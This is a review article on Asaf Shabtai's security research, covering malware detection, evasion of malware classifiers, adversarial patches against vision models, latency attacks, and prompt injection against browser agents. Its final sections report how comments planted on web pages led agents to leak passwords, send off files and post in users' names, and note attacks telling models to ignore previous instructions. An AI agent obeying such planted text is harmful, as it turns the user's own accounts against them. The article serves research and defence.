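# Asaf Shabtai's research on adversarial attacks, language-model security and red-teaming

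## Asaf Shabtai's path from detecting malware to attacking the detectors

Asaf Shabtai is a computer-security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva, Israel. His early papers used machine learning to recognise malicious software (malware) by its behaviour. Much of his later work is in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. He started with malware classifiers and moved on to vision systems and software built on large language models.

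Asaf Shabtai is a full professor and laboratory head in Ben-Gurion University's Faculty of Computer and Information Science, according to the university's page *Prof. Asaf Shabtai*. He took all his degrees there: two bachelor's degrees in 1998, one in mathematics and computer science and one in information systems engineering, then a master's (2003) and a doctorate (2011) in information systems engineering. The dates come from *Meet the team*, a staff page of Cyber@BGU, the umbrella body for the university's security research. Since 2005 he has led projects at the university with funding from the German telecoms company Deutsche Telekom, two Israeli ministries and several security firms. In *Google Android*, an early paper reviewing the operating system's security, Fledel, Shabtai and colleagues give their address as Deutsche Telekom Laboratories at Ben-Gurion University.

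He has also helped to run the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), one of the field's regular meetings. He was one of five signatories of *Chairs' introduction and welcome to AISec 2018* (Afroz, Biggio and colleagues, 2018), which opened the Toronto workshop. He helped to organise the London workshop a year later, and the university's research portal holds its *Chairs introduction and welcome to AISec 2019* (2019).

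### Andromaly

When Shabtai and his colleagues began work on Android, they had no Android malware to study. Shabtai and Elovici (2010) instead tested whether their detector could tell games from tools, reasoning that a system able to learn that difference might also learn to tell harmless programs from malicious ones. Shabtai, Kanonov and colleagues (2012) gave a fuller account in *Andromaly*, published in the *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems*. For that study, they wrote four malicious applications and tried to detect them.

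Andromaly runs on the phone and looks for malware by monitoring behaviour, without inspecting an application's code. *Dynamic detection of mobile malware using smartphone data and machine learning* (Panman de Wit, van der Ham and Bucur, 2021) lists Andromaly's 14 kinds of measurement: touch screen, keyboard, scheduler, processor load, messaging, power, memory, applications, calls, processes, network, hardware, the LED and Binder, Android's channel for messages between processes. No single reading identifies malware, but a program that secretly sends text messages or copies files should produce a different combination of readings from one that does not.

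Andromaly gathers the readings from a given moment into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and passes it to one or more detectors, which can be hand-written rules or learned models. The Threat Weighting Unit, described in *FeatureAnalytics* (2018), then combines their outputs into one assessment. Andromaly also checks the history of past alerts before it raises a new one, which reduces false alarms, according to *Vulnerability Detection Approaches on Application Behaviors in Mobile Environment* (2023).

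Many of the readings carry little information about malware, so the authors ranked them and kept only the highest-ranked. They compared three standard ranking methods. Information gain measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The Fisher score compares the distance between the two classes' averages with the spread within each class. The chi-square test checks whether the feature and label are independent. They then tried each ranking, cut off at several lengths, with six learning methods: a decision tree (J48), naive Bayes, a Bayesian network, logistic regression, k-means clustering and a histogram-based method.

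For the trial they ran 40 harmless applications and four malicious ones of their own on two phones. The malicious ones were a denial-of-service Trojan, a Trojan that abused text messages and two kinds of spyware. The decision tree did best when training and test data came from the same phone, and naive Bayes did best when the test phone had not been used in training. The second case is closer to real use, since a vendor would train a detector once and ship it to many customers.

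In their survey table, Panman de Wit and colleagues summarize the results as an accuracy of 0.81, a detection rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.48. These figures cannot all come from a single test. Accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of harmless samples correctly passed (here 0.52), so it could not exceed 0.79. Unless the table contains an error, the figures must come from different runs or from averages across runs. If the false-alarm rate is roughly right, the detector was far from usable. If one sample in a hundred came from malware, it would raise about sixty false alarms for every true one.

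The other weakness is the malware, which consisted of four programs written by the people who designed the detector. Four programs on two phones provide little evidence of what criminals would produce. *PermDroid* makes the same criticism more than a decade later, noting that the trial used only simulated malware.

Later tests with real samples supported the worry about false alarms. Amos and colleagues tested classifiers on emulated phones, using the same features as Andromaly, and got false-alarm rates between 14.55% and 44.36%, which *Accurate mobile malware detection and classification in the cloud* calls "completely impractical". SherLock, a dataset that Yisroel Mirsky, Shabtai and three colleagues at Ben-Gurion presented in 2016, made a more realistic trial possible. It holds readings from the phones of 47 volunteers who ran both harmless and malicious applications in everyday use.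 Using a year of that data, Panman de Wit and colleagues trained classifiers, the best general one of which had a false-alarm rate of only 0.9% but missed 38% of the malicious activity. They also found that device-wide readings, which make up most of Andromaly's features, predicted poorly without readings for each application.

The university's portal recorded 605 Scopus citations for the Andromaly paper. The group also extended behavioural detection to other devices. In *Kitsune*, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), with Shabtai as last author, built a network intrusion detector from many small autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input and do it badly when the traffic is unlike anything in training. The detector needs no labelled attacks and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The paper appeared at NDSS, a leading security conference, and the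 team released the core algorithm's source code.

### Turning on the classifiers

All of these detectors face an opponent who can adapt. Ishai Rosenberg, Shabtai, Lior Rokach and Yuval Elovici took that opponent's role in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), which they presented in 2018 at RAID, a research symposium on attacks and intrusions.

Their targets were classifiers that read a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start a network connection. The sequence of calls is a good indication of what a program is doing, and some commercial security products rely on it. The researchers could not obtain such a product to test, so they trained 14 classifiers of their own. They ran 500,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, for two minutes each in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records every call. Filtering left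 about 400,000 usable recordings. Some malware families, including the WannaCry ransomware, appeared only in the test set, so that the classifiers would be tested on families absent from their training data.

The attack left the trained classifiers alone and changed only what they read. That makes it an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which the adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. The altered input is an adversarial example. In general form the attacker's problem is to

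find a change d such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x), subject to limits on d,

where x is the original input and f(x) is the model's output for it. Without the limits the problem would be trivial, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by handing it a different file. For images the usual limit is that d should be too small for a person to notice. Malware calls for another kind of limit, because removing or changing one call can break the program. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore allowed themselves only to insert calls, chosen so that the program went on doing what it did before. (The plus sign is loose notation here, since an inserted call pushes all the later ones along.)

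The difficulty of the problem depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal workings and can calculate how each possible change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker in this paper wants working malware that passes as harmless. He knows which calls the classifier monitors and how it encodes them, but not the model's type or parameters. He can submit call sequences and see whether each is classified as malicious or benign, but not a score.

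With so little information, the attacker builds a substitute model. Rosenberg and colleagues started with 70 recordings, labeled them using the target classifier, and trained a small neural network on the results. They then generated synthetic variants of the recordings, shifted in the directions that most affected the substitute's output, labeled these with the target too, and retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 2,240 examples after five rounds. By then the substitute resembled the target closely enough to stand in for it, and because they had full access to the substitute, they could use white-box methods to choose which calls to insert. The procedure depends on transferability, meaning that adversarial examples made against one model often fool another that learned a similar task.

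The attack was tested on the 18,000 malicious samples in the test set. The evasion rates below are the share of originally detected malware that passed as benign after it was altered.

| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 96.42% | 100% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads sequences in order) | 98.26% | 99.99% |
| Random forest | 98.90% | 99.44% |
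| Fully connected network | 94.70% | 95.66% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.90% | 93.48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.10% | 71.45% |
| Support vector machine | 86.18% | 70.90% |
| Logistic regression | 89.22% | 69.73% |

High accuracy on ordinary malware did not protect classifiers from the attack. The random forest was the most accurate of the 14 classifiers but missed nearly all the modified malware, while the three models that held up best were among the four least accurate. The researchers attribute the attack's lower success rates against these simpler models to their substitute model, a recurrent network whose dividing line between malicious and benign lay further from the simpler models' own, so the results don't show that simpler models are safer. An attacker who guessed the type of model better might succeed more often. Against the fully connected network, adding carefully chosen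 calls succeeded 95.66% of the time, compared with 50.29% for random ones, though the random additions' success shows that the network was already fragile.

Evading a detector is useless if the changes disable the malware, but earlier researchers had mostly not checked for this. Rosenberg and colleagues ran every altered sample in the sandbox again and compared the recordings. In all 18,000 cases, the original calls appeared in the same order with the same results. They also examined one altered copy of WannaCry by hand. The LSTM classifier had detected the original but classified the copy as benign, and the copy still encrypted files.

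A natural defence is to give the classifier more than one kind of evidence. The researchers tested this on a smaller dataset, using a hybrid model that read both the calls and the text strings in the file. Inserting calls alone succeeded in 45.95% of cases, against 96.03% for a similar classifier that read only calls. When the attacker also altered the strings, the success rate rose to 82.27%. The extra evidence made the attack harder but did not stop it, at least when the attacker could alter every kind of evidence the model used.

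It is harder to say how far this carries over to commercial products. The researchers built both the attack and the classifier it targeted, and a real product may combine its classifier with other checks that the experiment left out. Their attacker also had the advantages of knowing which calls were monitored, drawing his 70 starting samples from the same pool as the test data, and being able to query the target thousands of times without being blocked. The paper describes an extension to classifiers that also use the arguments of each call, but gives no success rate for it. The experiment does show that an attacker who can get verdicts from a classifier of this type does not need to know its internals to evade it, which is still a problem for vendors. The same four authors published a defence in 2021 and a survey of attacks and defences across cyber security in 2022.

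### The research group

By 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed 89 journal articles and 109 conference papers by Shabtai, nearly all with several authors. Elovici, who directs the Telekom Innovation Laboratories at the university, co-wrote most of the recent ones. Two of the laboratories' managers, Dudu Mimran and Oleg Brodt, are also frequent co-authors, so Deutsche Telekom takes part in the research as well as funding it.

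Shabtai's other frequent co-authors vary by subject. Ron Bitton and Edan Habler have worked with him on the security of aircraft and mobile networks, and Bitton has also worked with him on the risks of machine-learning systems in commercial use. Omer Hofman and Amit Giloni have co-written papers on protecting object detectors, the models that find and label things in a picture. Alon Zolfi, Amit Baras and Avishag Shapira wrote many of the attacks on these models and on other vision systems. Battista Biggio, who chaired AISec 2018 with Shabtai, joined him and Moshe Kravchik in 2021 for a study of poisoning attacks on the detectors that protect industrial control systems.

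After the malware paper, the range of targets widened quickly. In 2021 and 2022 the bibliography lists attacks on stock-trading algorithms, hate-speech filters, wiretapping systems and face recognition, along with one that changes the timing of network traffic. From 2024 a growing share of the papers concerns language models, either as tools for defenders or as systems that need defending.

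## Attacks on vision models: hiding objects, defeating face recognition and slowing systems down

An attacker can alter any pixel of a photograph, whereas altering a malicious program can stop it from working. From 2020 onwards, Shabtai and his co-authors used this freedom to attack several kinds of vision model. They hid stop signs from an object detector with a sticker on the camera lens, and people from face recognition with a printed mask. Their later papers turned to availability attacks, which make a model slower or more expensive to run, ideally without changing its answers.

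The attacks all use much the same method. Training a neural network means calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image or pattern instead. To do this, the attacker writes a loss function, whose value falls as the attack improves, calculates how each part of the pattern affects that value, and changes the pattern a little at a time to lower it. This requires white-box access, either to the target or to a model that resembles it. Most of the patterns are also universal perturbations, meaning the attacker computes one from a set of training images and then uses it unchanged on new images.

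### A sticker on the camera lens

Researchers had already hidden stop signs from vision models by putting a sticker on each sign. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) instead put a single semi-transparent sticker on the camera lens, where it affects every sign the camera films. The attacker needs access to the lens, for instance in the supply chain.

The main target was YOLOv5, a fast and then-new object detector. For each candidate box, YOLOv5 estimates the probability that the box contains any object and the probability that the object belongs to a given class. The attack lowers the product of the two for stop signs but not for other classes, since a car that suddenly stopped detecting everything would soon attract attention.

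Nobody can line up a sticker on a lens to the exact pixel, so a fine-grained pattern would be useless. The researchers used eight blurry ovals instead. The optimisation chose each oval's position, size, slant and colour, and the researchers fixed the number of ovals and their maximum opacity by hand. To predict what the camera would record through the sticker, they blended the two pixel by pixel:

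recorded pixel = (1 − a) × image + a × patch colour

Here a is the sticker's opacity at that point, from 0 (clear) to 1 (opaque). If the scene's brightness is 200, the patch colour is 50 and a is 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155.

The loss has four parts, with weights that add up to 1:

- The detector's confidence in stop signs gets 0.74.
- The overlap between the predicted box and the sign's true position gets 0.15, so the attack also gains by shifting a box it cannot remove. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
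- Any change in confidence for the other classes gets 0.1.
- Colours that a printer cannot reproduce get 0.01.

In a digital test on frames from driving videos, the patch cut the detector's average precision on stop signs from 95.17% to 52.7%. This score reflects both missed signs and false detections. Adding more ovals hid more signs but also further impaired detection of the other object classes.

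For the physical test, the researchers printed the patch on transparent paper, stuck it to a webcam and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. The detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs and still found nearly 80% of the other objects. A patch of random ovals hid 20.57% of the signs and almost as many other objects as the optimised patch did. About half of the effect on stop signs therefore came from having any blotches on the lens, and optimising the patch hid few additional objects of other classes. A plain red film hid 93.3% of the signs, but also 82.7% of the other objects.

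The percentages count appearances in the video. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have little time to respond. The researchers did not try the optimised patch on a car. They used plain cyan and red films in their demonstration on a Tesla Model X, which displayed a red traffic light as green and missed a stop sign.

The patch also worked against detectors that were not used to design it. Average precision on stop signs fell from 94.31% to 54.53% on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54% to 57.36% on YOLOv2, both older than YOLOv5.

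Commercial systems have proved harder to attack than research models. In tests reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of commercial sign-recognition systems, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it. This would also limit a lens patch. If a single detection is enough to store the sign, hiding it in other frames achieves little, although the patch would still delay that detection.

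### A face mask that defeats recognition

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should give similar embeddings. The system compares the embedding from the camera with those of the people on file, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the best match passes a threshold, the system reports that person's name.

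In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) studied how someone whose face is in a recognition system's database could avoid being recognised. Earlier researchers had tried patterned glasses, stickers on hats and make-up, which can look odd in public. Zolfi and colleagues used a patterned face mask because masks attracted no attention during the pandemic. They looked for one pattern that would work for anybody, so that a wearer would not need expertise or a personalised pattern.

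The main difficulty was making a flat pattern behave during optimisation as it would on a real face. For each training photograph, the software locates landmarks such as the nose and jaw to determine where the mask should sit. A second model estimates the face's three-dimensional shape. The software uses that shape to spread the photograph and the mask onto a flat map of the face's surface, combines them there, and projects the result back into an ordinary picture. It also randomly shifts and rotates the mask slightly and varies its brightness, contrast and noise, to imitate a badly fitted mask or poor lighting. Every step is differentiable, so the software can calculate how each mask pixel affects the final similarity score.

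The loss is the average cosine similarity between the masked faces' embeddings and those on file for the same people, plus a small penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The training set contained only five photographs of each of 50 men and 50 women.

In digital tests on other people's photographs, the mask cut average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A pattern made for one person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. The mask also transferred between models. When the researchers trained it on a 100-layer network, similarity fell to 0.168 on a 50-layer version and 0.282 on an 18-layer one. The mask transferred less well from a model trained by a different method, MagFace, but it still cut similarity on the 100-layer network to 0.255. All nine models were variants of one architecture, ResNet, so these results are weak evidence of how well the mask would transfer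 to a very different design.

The researchers then printed the pattern and set up a surveillance camera in a corridor. Thirty volunteers, 15 men and 15 women, each walked along the corridor seven times. The attack was white-box. The system required a similarity of at least 0.38 to declare a match, a threshold chosen to give a false match 1% of the time.

| What the volunteer wore | Share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
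|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

A security guard would care more about alerts than about single frames. The system raised an alert after recognising someone in seven frames out of ten. Under this rule, it identified one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask, and at least 25 of the 30 in every control condition.

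The masks with ordinary faces on them worked much better than a blue mask. The optimised pattern also looked like the lower half of a man's face, even when the researchers trained it only on women, so part of the effect may come from giving the model a false mouth and chin. A fairly effective countermeasure was to digitally paint a blue mask over the adversarial one. In the corridor footage, this raised recognition from 5.72% of frames to 57.3%, slightly more than for people who had worn a real blue mask.

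Later work suggests that newer face-recognition models have the same weakness, though it used different patterns. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) projected simple coloured shapes onto parts of the face. In simulation, this degraded the performance of every state-of-the-art model they tested, and results on real people were promising. Commercial systems are again harder to fool. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition, says a central challenge for wearable attacks is transfer to unknown commercial systems that the attacker cannot query first.

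### Phantom objects that slow a detector down

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that slows down object detectors. Speed matters in a self-driving car, where detecting a pedestrian too late is little better than not detecting them at all.

An attacker can slow YOLO down by targeting non-maximum suppression (NMS), which runs after the neural network. The network itself does the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size, so adding objects does not slow it down. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one object, and NMS removes the duplicates. Boxes with low confidence drop out first. NMS then sorts the rest by confidence, keeps the top one and discards every box of the same class that overlaps it too much (an IoU above 0.45 in these experiments). It repeats this with the remaining boxes until none are left.

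When boxes overlap heavily, each round clears away many of them. When they do not, each round removes only one, and NMS ends up comparing every pair. For n boxes that makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons: 19,900 for 200 boxes, and about 200 million for 20,000. (The paper calls this growth factorial, but it is quadratic.)

In practice, many implementations limit the number of boxes they accept, and a graphics processor (GPU) can make many comparisons at once. In the paper's tests, increasing the number of boxes from 80 to 9,000 raised NMS time about sixfold, from 2.2 to 13 milliseconds, while the number of pairs grew almost 13,000-fold.

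To overload NMS with candidate boxes, the researchers computed a universal perturbation using a three-part loss. The first part raises the confidence of boxes below the threshold, but only up to the threshold, so that the optimisation focuses on boxes that have not yet passed. The second shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less. The third rewards keeping the real objects' boxes in place, which makes the attack harder to notice. The resulting pattern looks like thousands of tiny cars, mostly near the edges of the picture, where real objects are rarer.

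The value of shrinking the boxes is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues found that it added time when the number of boxes was similar, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded from their analysis in *Overload* that the total number of boxes entering NMS determines the time and the number that survive hardly matters.

The attack was digital and white-box. The attacker must know the detector and be able to add the pattern to each frame between the camera and the model, which is a demanding requirement. Someone with that much access to a car's video could probably do worse things than slow down the detector. The researchers suggested a patch on the lens as a next step.

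With settings that balanced slowdown against stealth, the attack increased total processing time by 45%, and YOLOv5 still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test with settings that ignored stealth, the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. In the still-image experiments, those same settings preserved only 18% of the original objects. The paper does not show a slowdown as large as the one in the video test from an attack that also leaves detection largely intact.

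A pattern trained only on YOLOv5 had no effect on the speed of YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but one trained on all three models slowed all of them. An attacker who can list the likely models therefore does not need to know which one is in use.

These attacks have performed poorly in re-tests. *Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports "very limited negative effects" in realistic settings. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered four attacks, including Phantom Sponges, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks failed to transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. The Phantom Sponges pattern also stopped working when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. This last result conflicts with the original video test, which used a pattern trained on a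 different driving dataset.

The re-test also concluded that NMS on a GPU could not receive enough boxes to delay a system by a tenth of a second. Gu and colleagues point out that this conclusion comes from timing NMS on artificial boxes and calculating the rest, without timing each attack on each platform. The risk is greater when NMS runs on a CPU, and it depends heavily on the model. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough to cause a two-second delay, whereas YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which keeps the delay under half a second.

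Some newer detectors have dropped NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three of them (YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR) and found that their running time stayed the same to within 1%. But the false objects still reached the tracker, the next stage, which follows each object from frame to frame, and slowed it down instead. With changes too small to see, total time with one common tracker rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and the system missed no deadlines. With changes four times as large, the worst case was 13.54 times slower. Removing NMS thus moved the slowdown to the tracker, where it appears to be milder unless the attacker can use a visible pattern.

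### Cancelling the savings from quantization

NMS happens to need more computation for some inputs, but engineers also design some models to use less computation on easy inputs. In *QuantAttack*, Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) tried to cancel one such saving.

Quantization means storing and multiplying a network's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and time. A few unusually large values need the extra precision. LLM.int8(), the widely used method they attacked, finds those values while the model is running, so it is a form of dynamic quantization. At each quantized layer, it checks the columns of the input matrix. If a column has even one value above 6 or below −6, the method uses 16-bit multiplication for the whole column. It uses 8-bit multiplication for the rest.

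The main targets were ViT and DeiT, two vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them as a sequence. The attacker has white-box access and may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. The loss takes the four largest values in each column and pulls any below the threshold towards 70. A second term keeps the model's class scores close to the originals, so that its answers do not reveal the attack.

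On ViT, the attack increased the number of 16-bit operations almost seventeenfold. Memory use rose by 17.2%, GPU time by 9% and energy use by 7%, and the model gave the same answer as before for 90% of the images. The slowdown was modest partly because the attack created extreme values only in the last three of the model's twelve blocks. In the earlier blocks, layers that rescale the numbers kept them small. A 9% delay would seldom matter to a service with spare capacity, but the extra memory could matter more on a device already close to its memory limit.

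An altered image can also affect other customers of a shared service, because these services often process several customers' images as one batch. LLM.int8() stacks the whole batch into a single matrix, so an extreme value from one image causes the other images' numbers in that column to be multiplied in 16-bit precision too. One altered image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two, but by only 3.5% in a batch of 16.

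As with Phantom Sponges, the attacker has to know the model or at least have a shortlist of candidates. Images made for ViT barely affected DeiT, and vice versa, but images trained on both raised GPU time by 7% or more on each. Limiting high-precision operations cut the increase in such operations under attack from 1,681% to 251%, without harming accuracy on normal images. Static quantization, which sets the precision in advance, would remove this vulnerability. But when the researchers stopped trying to preserve the model's answers, their altered images cut accuracy to about 10% under two static methods, compared with 20% to 26% under LLM.int8().

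*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to token sparsification, which reduces computation by dropping the less informative squares of an image partway through a vision transformer. Against one such method, the altered images cancelled 74% of that reduction and raised energy use by 72% and memory use by 37%, but increased running time by only 8%.

Newer designs that save computation in this way have a similar weakness. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe an attack on mixture-of-experts language models, which process each piece of text with only a few of their many sub-networks. Prompts full of repeated text made the model send everything to the same few sub-networks, and Mixtral-8x7B took about three times as long to respond.

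## Attacks on applications and agents built on language models

An LLM-based application is software that passes text to a large language model and uses its output, often with tools and stored data. An attacker can reach such an application through any input it processes. A few ordinary sentences in the right input can be enough, whereas the attacks on vision models needed an optimised pattern and usually some access to the model's weights.

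In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email the application has fetched all reach the model as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts, and companies train models to give some parts more authority than others, but a label is only more input to the same network. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no reliable way to do this.

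The harm from a planted instruction depends on what the application can do. A chatbot that follows it may give a wrong answer, but an agent, which chooses and carries out actions, may publish something or give away a password. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026), Shabtai's co-authors Oleg Brodt and Ben Nassi, with others, treat prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack that resembles a malware campaign.

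### From a web comment to the user's accounts

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, attacked agents that operate a web browser for their user. Such an agent sends the content of the current page and the user's task to the model, then carries out the action the model returns, such as clicking a button. It repeats this process with each resulting page.

The attacker in this study can only put content on pages the agent may visit, for instance by posting a comment or buying an advertisement. He cannot tamper with the agent's code, the browser or the user's request, or see the model's reasoning. The researchers built City-Explorer, a website about European cities, and posted their instructions in its comments, either as text or inside an image. They then gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising the page.

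The comments were disguised as help with the agent's task, for example as a notice that the page was out of date and a better version was elsewhere. They did not tell the agent to abandon the task. The researchers call this task-aligned injection. One comment offered a fuller summary to anyone who joined a video meeting. The agent joined with camera and microphone on, and gave the better summary as its reason.

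They tested four agents with different levels of access. Do Browser is an extension in the user's own browser, so it can use every account the user is logged in to. Browser Use opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the saved logins but with access to local files. OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator run on remote machines, though Operator can keep logins that the user gives it. The researchers list nine kinds of harm:

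| Harm | What the agent must have | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the camera or microphone | Permission the user gave the site earlier | Do Browser joined the attacker's meeting |
| Collecting private information | A logged-in account or stored credentials | No worked example |
| Stealing credentials | Autofilled passwords or a logged-in account | Do Browser uncovered a Facebook password and sent it to the attacker |
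| Copying local files | Access to the file system | Browser Use sent off a system file |
| Abandoning the task | Nothing special | No worked example |
| Repeating an action endlessly | Nothing special | OpenOperator reloaded a page until it crashed |
| Acting in the user's name | A logged-in account or stored credentials | Do Browser posted a false confession of theft on Twitter |
| Visiting a site of the attacker's choice | Nothing special | Operator left for a BBC page |
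| Giving the user false information | Nothing special | Operator described New York instead of the page |

The endless loop is an availability attack, like the ones on object detectors, but it needs no knowledge of the model.

The success rates of 80% to 100% come from Browser Use. For the other three agents, the researchers describe individual successes without giving rates. They tested Browser Use with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, using models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Denial-of-service attacks and redirections succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, and file theft and social-media posts in 80% to 100%. The lower figures are imprecise because 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The researchers also sometimes reworded the harder attacks to suit a model, as a real attacker could.

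Operator was the hardest to misuse. OpenAI had trained its model against such attacks, and the agent normally asked for confirmation before submitting anything. But when the user said they were going for coffee and asked it to handle a summary "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name without asking. The attack was much harder to carry out when the user had not said this. Suggestions also triggered fewer of its warnings than commands did, though the researchers do not report how many fewer.

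Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' weakness in following context. The models correctly identified the page as part of a travel site but failed to identify visits to Twitter or a news page as irrelevant to summarising it. Browser security offers little protection because it mostly guards against harmful code, and here a trusted agent is using ordinary functions. The explanation fits the agents' behaviour, but the researchers inferred it from that behaviour and did not test it separately.

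*LISAA* (2026), a later paper from Shabtai's group, tested the security awareness of chat assistants. Cohen, Agmon and colleagues wrote 100 realistic scenarios in which pleasing the user conflicts with avoiding an unstated security risk. Many widely used models showed medium-to-low awareness, and doing well on tests of security knowledge did not guarantee doing well on these scenarios.

*Mind the Web* proposes three kinds of remedies. The first gives people more control by requiring approval for sensitive actions or logging them. The second limits the agent from outside by granting only the permissions its task needs, capping the number of actions, and using a filter to look for planted instructions. The third checks the agent's reasoning, for instance by asking several models for the next action and proceeding only if most agree.

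The most interesting proposal is to have a second model judge the agent's actions. This judge receives the user's task and the action the agent is about to take, but neither the web page nor the agent's reasoning, so the planted text cannot reach it directly. Including the reasoning might improve its judgement but would also give the attacker a way to influence it. The judge would be little use against a false summary, since the user asked for a summary.

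The researchers did not test any of these defences. Most of them also take extra time or reduce the independence that makes an agent useful. An agent saves little work if the user must approve every click. The team reported the attacks to all four developers before submitting the paper. Browser Use's developers replied that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges.

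### Web agents in tests from late 2026

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run in November 2026. A harness is the software around the model that interprets the request, reads pages, plans and operates the browser. The team combined six open-source harnesses, including two versions of Browser Use, with seven models, and also tested commercial agents from Google and Anthropic.

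They set 505 attack tasks of three kinds: harmful requests from the user, prompt injections, and deceptive page designs such as misleading pop-ups. They paired each task with a harmless one that required the same clicks or typing. If an agent resisted an attack but also failed the harmless task, they excluded that case because the agent might have been incapable of carrying out the attack. Including such cases could make a less capable agent look safe when compared with others.

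Across the open-source harnesses, 32.55% of the remaining attacks succeeded. The results for individual models show where training has helped:

| Model | Harmful user requests that succeeded | Prompt injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.15% | 35.86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.81% | 37.59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.52% | 36.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.03% | 31.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.25% | 36.03% |
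| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44.73% | 29.48% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.94% | 27.78% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were far better than their predecessors at refusing harmful requests from users, but no better at resisting text planted on a page.

Wu and colleagues' prompt injections succeeded against Browser Use 35% to 41% of the time, compared with 80% or more for the attacks in *Mind the Web*. The difference probably comes mostly from the attacks rather than from progress. Wu's team used a fixed collection of methods from earlier research, some as blunt as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, whereas Shapira's team disguised its instructions as help and reworded them when necessary. Newer models cannot account for the difference, because with GPT-4o, a model from the 2025 trials, Browser Use's failure rate across all three kinds of attack was still only 36% to 39%. Browser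 Use itself may also have changed in the meantime.

Some pages in the injection set also complicate its figures because they contained no planted text, only an opportunity to do something unsafe, such as a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses. The SeeAct harness took the unsafe action on 50% of these pages and on 49.37% of those with planted text. Some agents evidently fill in whatever fields a page contains. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack text can even make a model more cautious.

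The main finding of 2025, that content on a page can divert an agent from an ordinary task to a harmful action, therefore still holds for the open-source agents. The commercial agents did better, but prompt injections still succeeded against Google's 14.29% of the time and Anthropic's 16.67%. Nobody repeated the tailored attacks in this comparison, so it is unknown whether their very high success rates would hold today. The comparison also left out Operator, OpenOperator and Do Browser, and its open-source harnesses ran on models no newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were no longer the leading models by then.

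The choice of harness greatly affected how well agents resisted attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 only 42.89%. Being good at web tasks did not make an agent safer, since Skyvern 2.0 was also the most capable harness, completing 85.25% of tasks against Agent-E's 61.33%.

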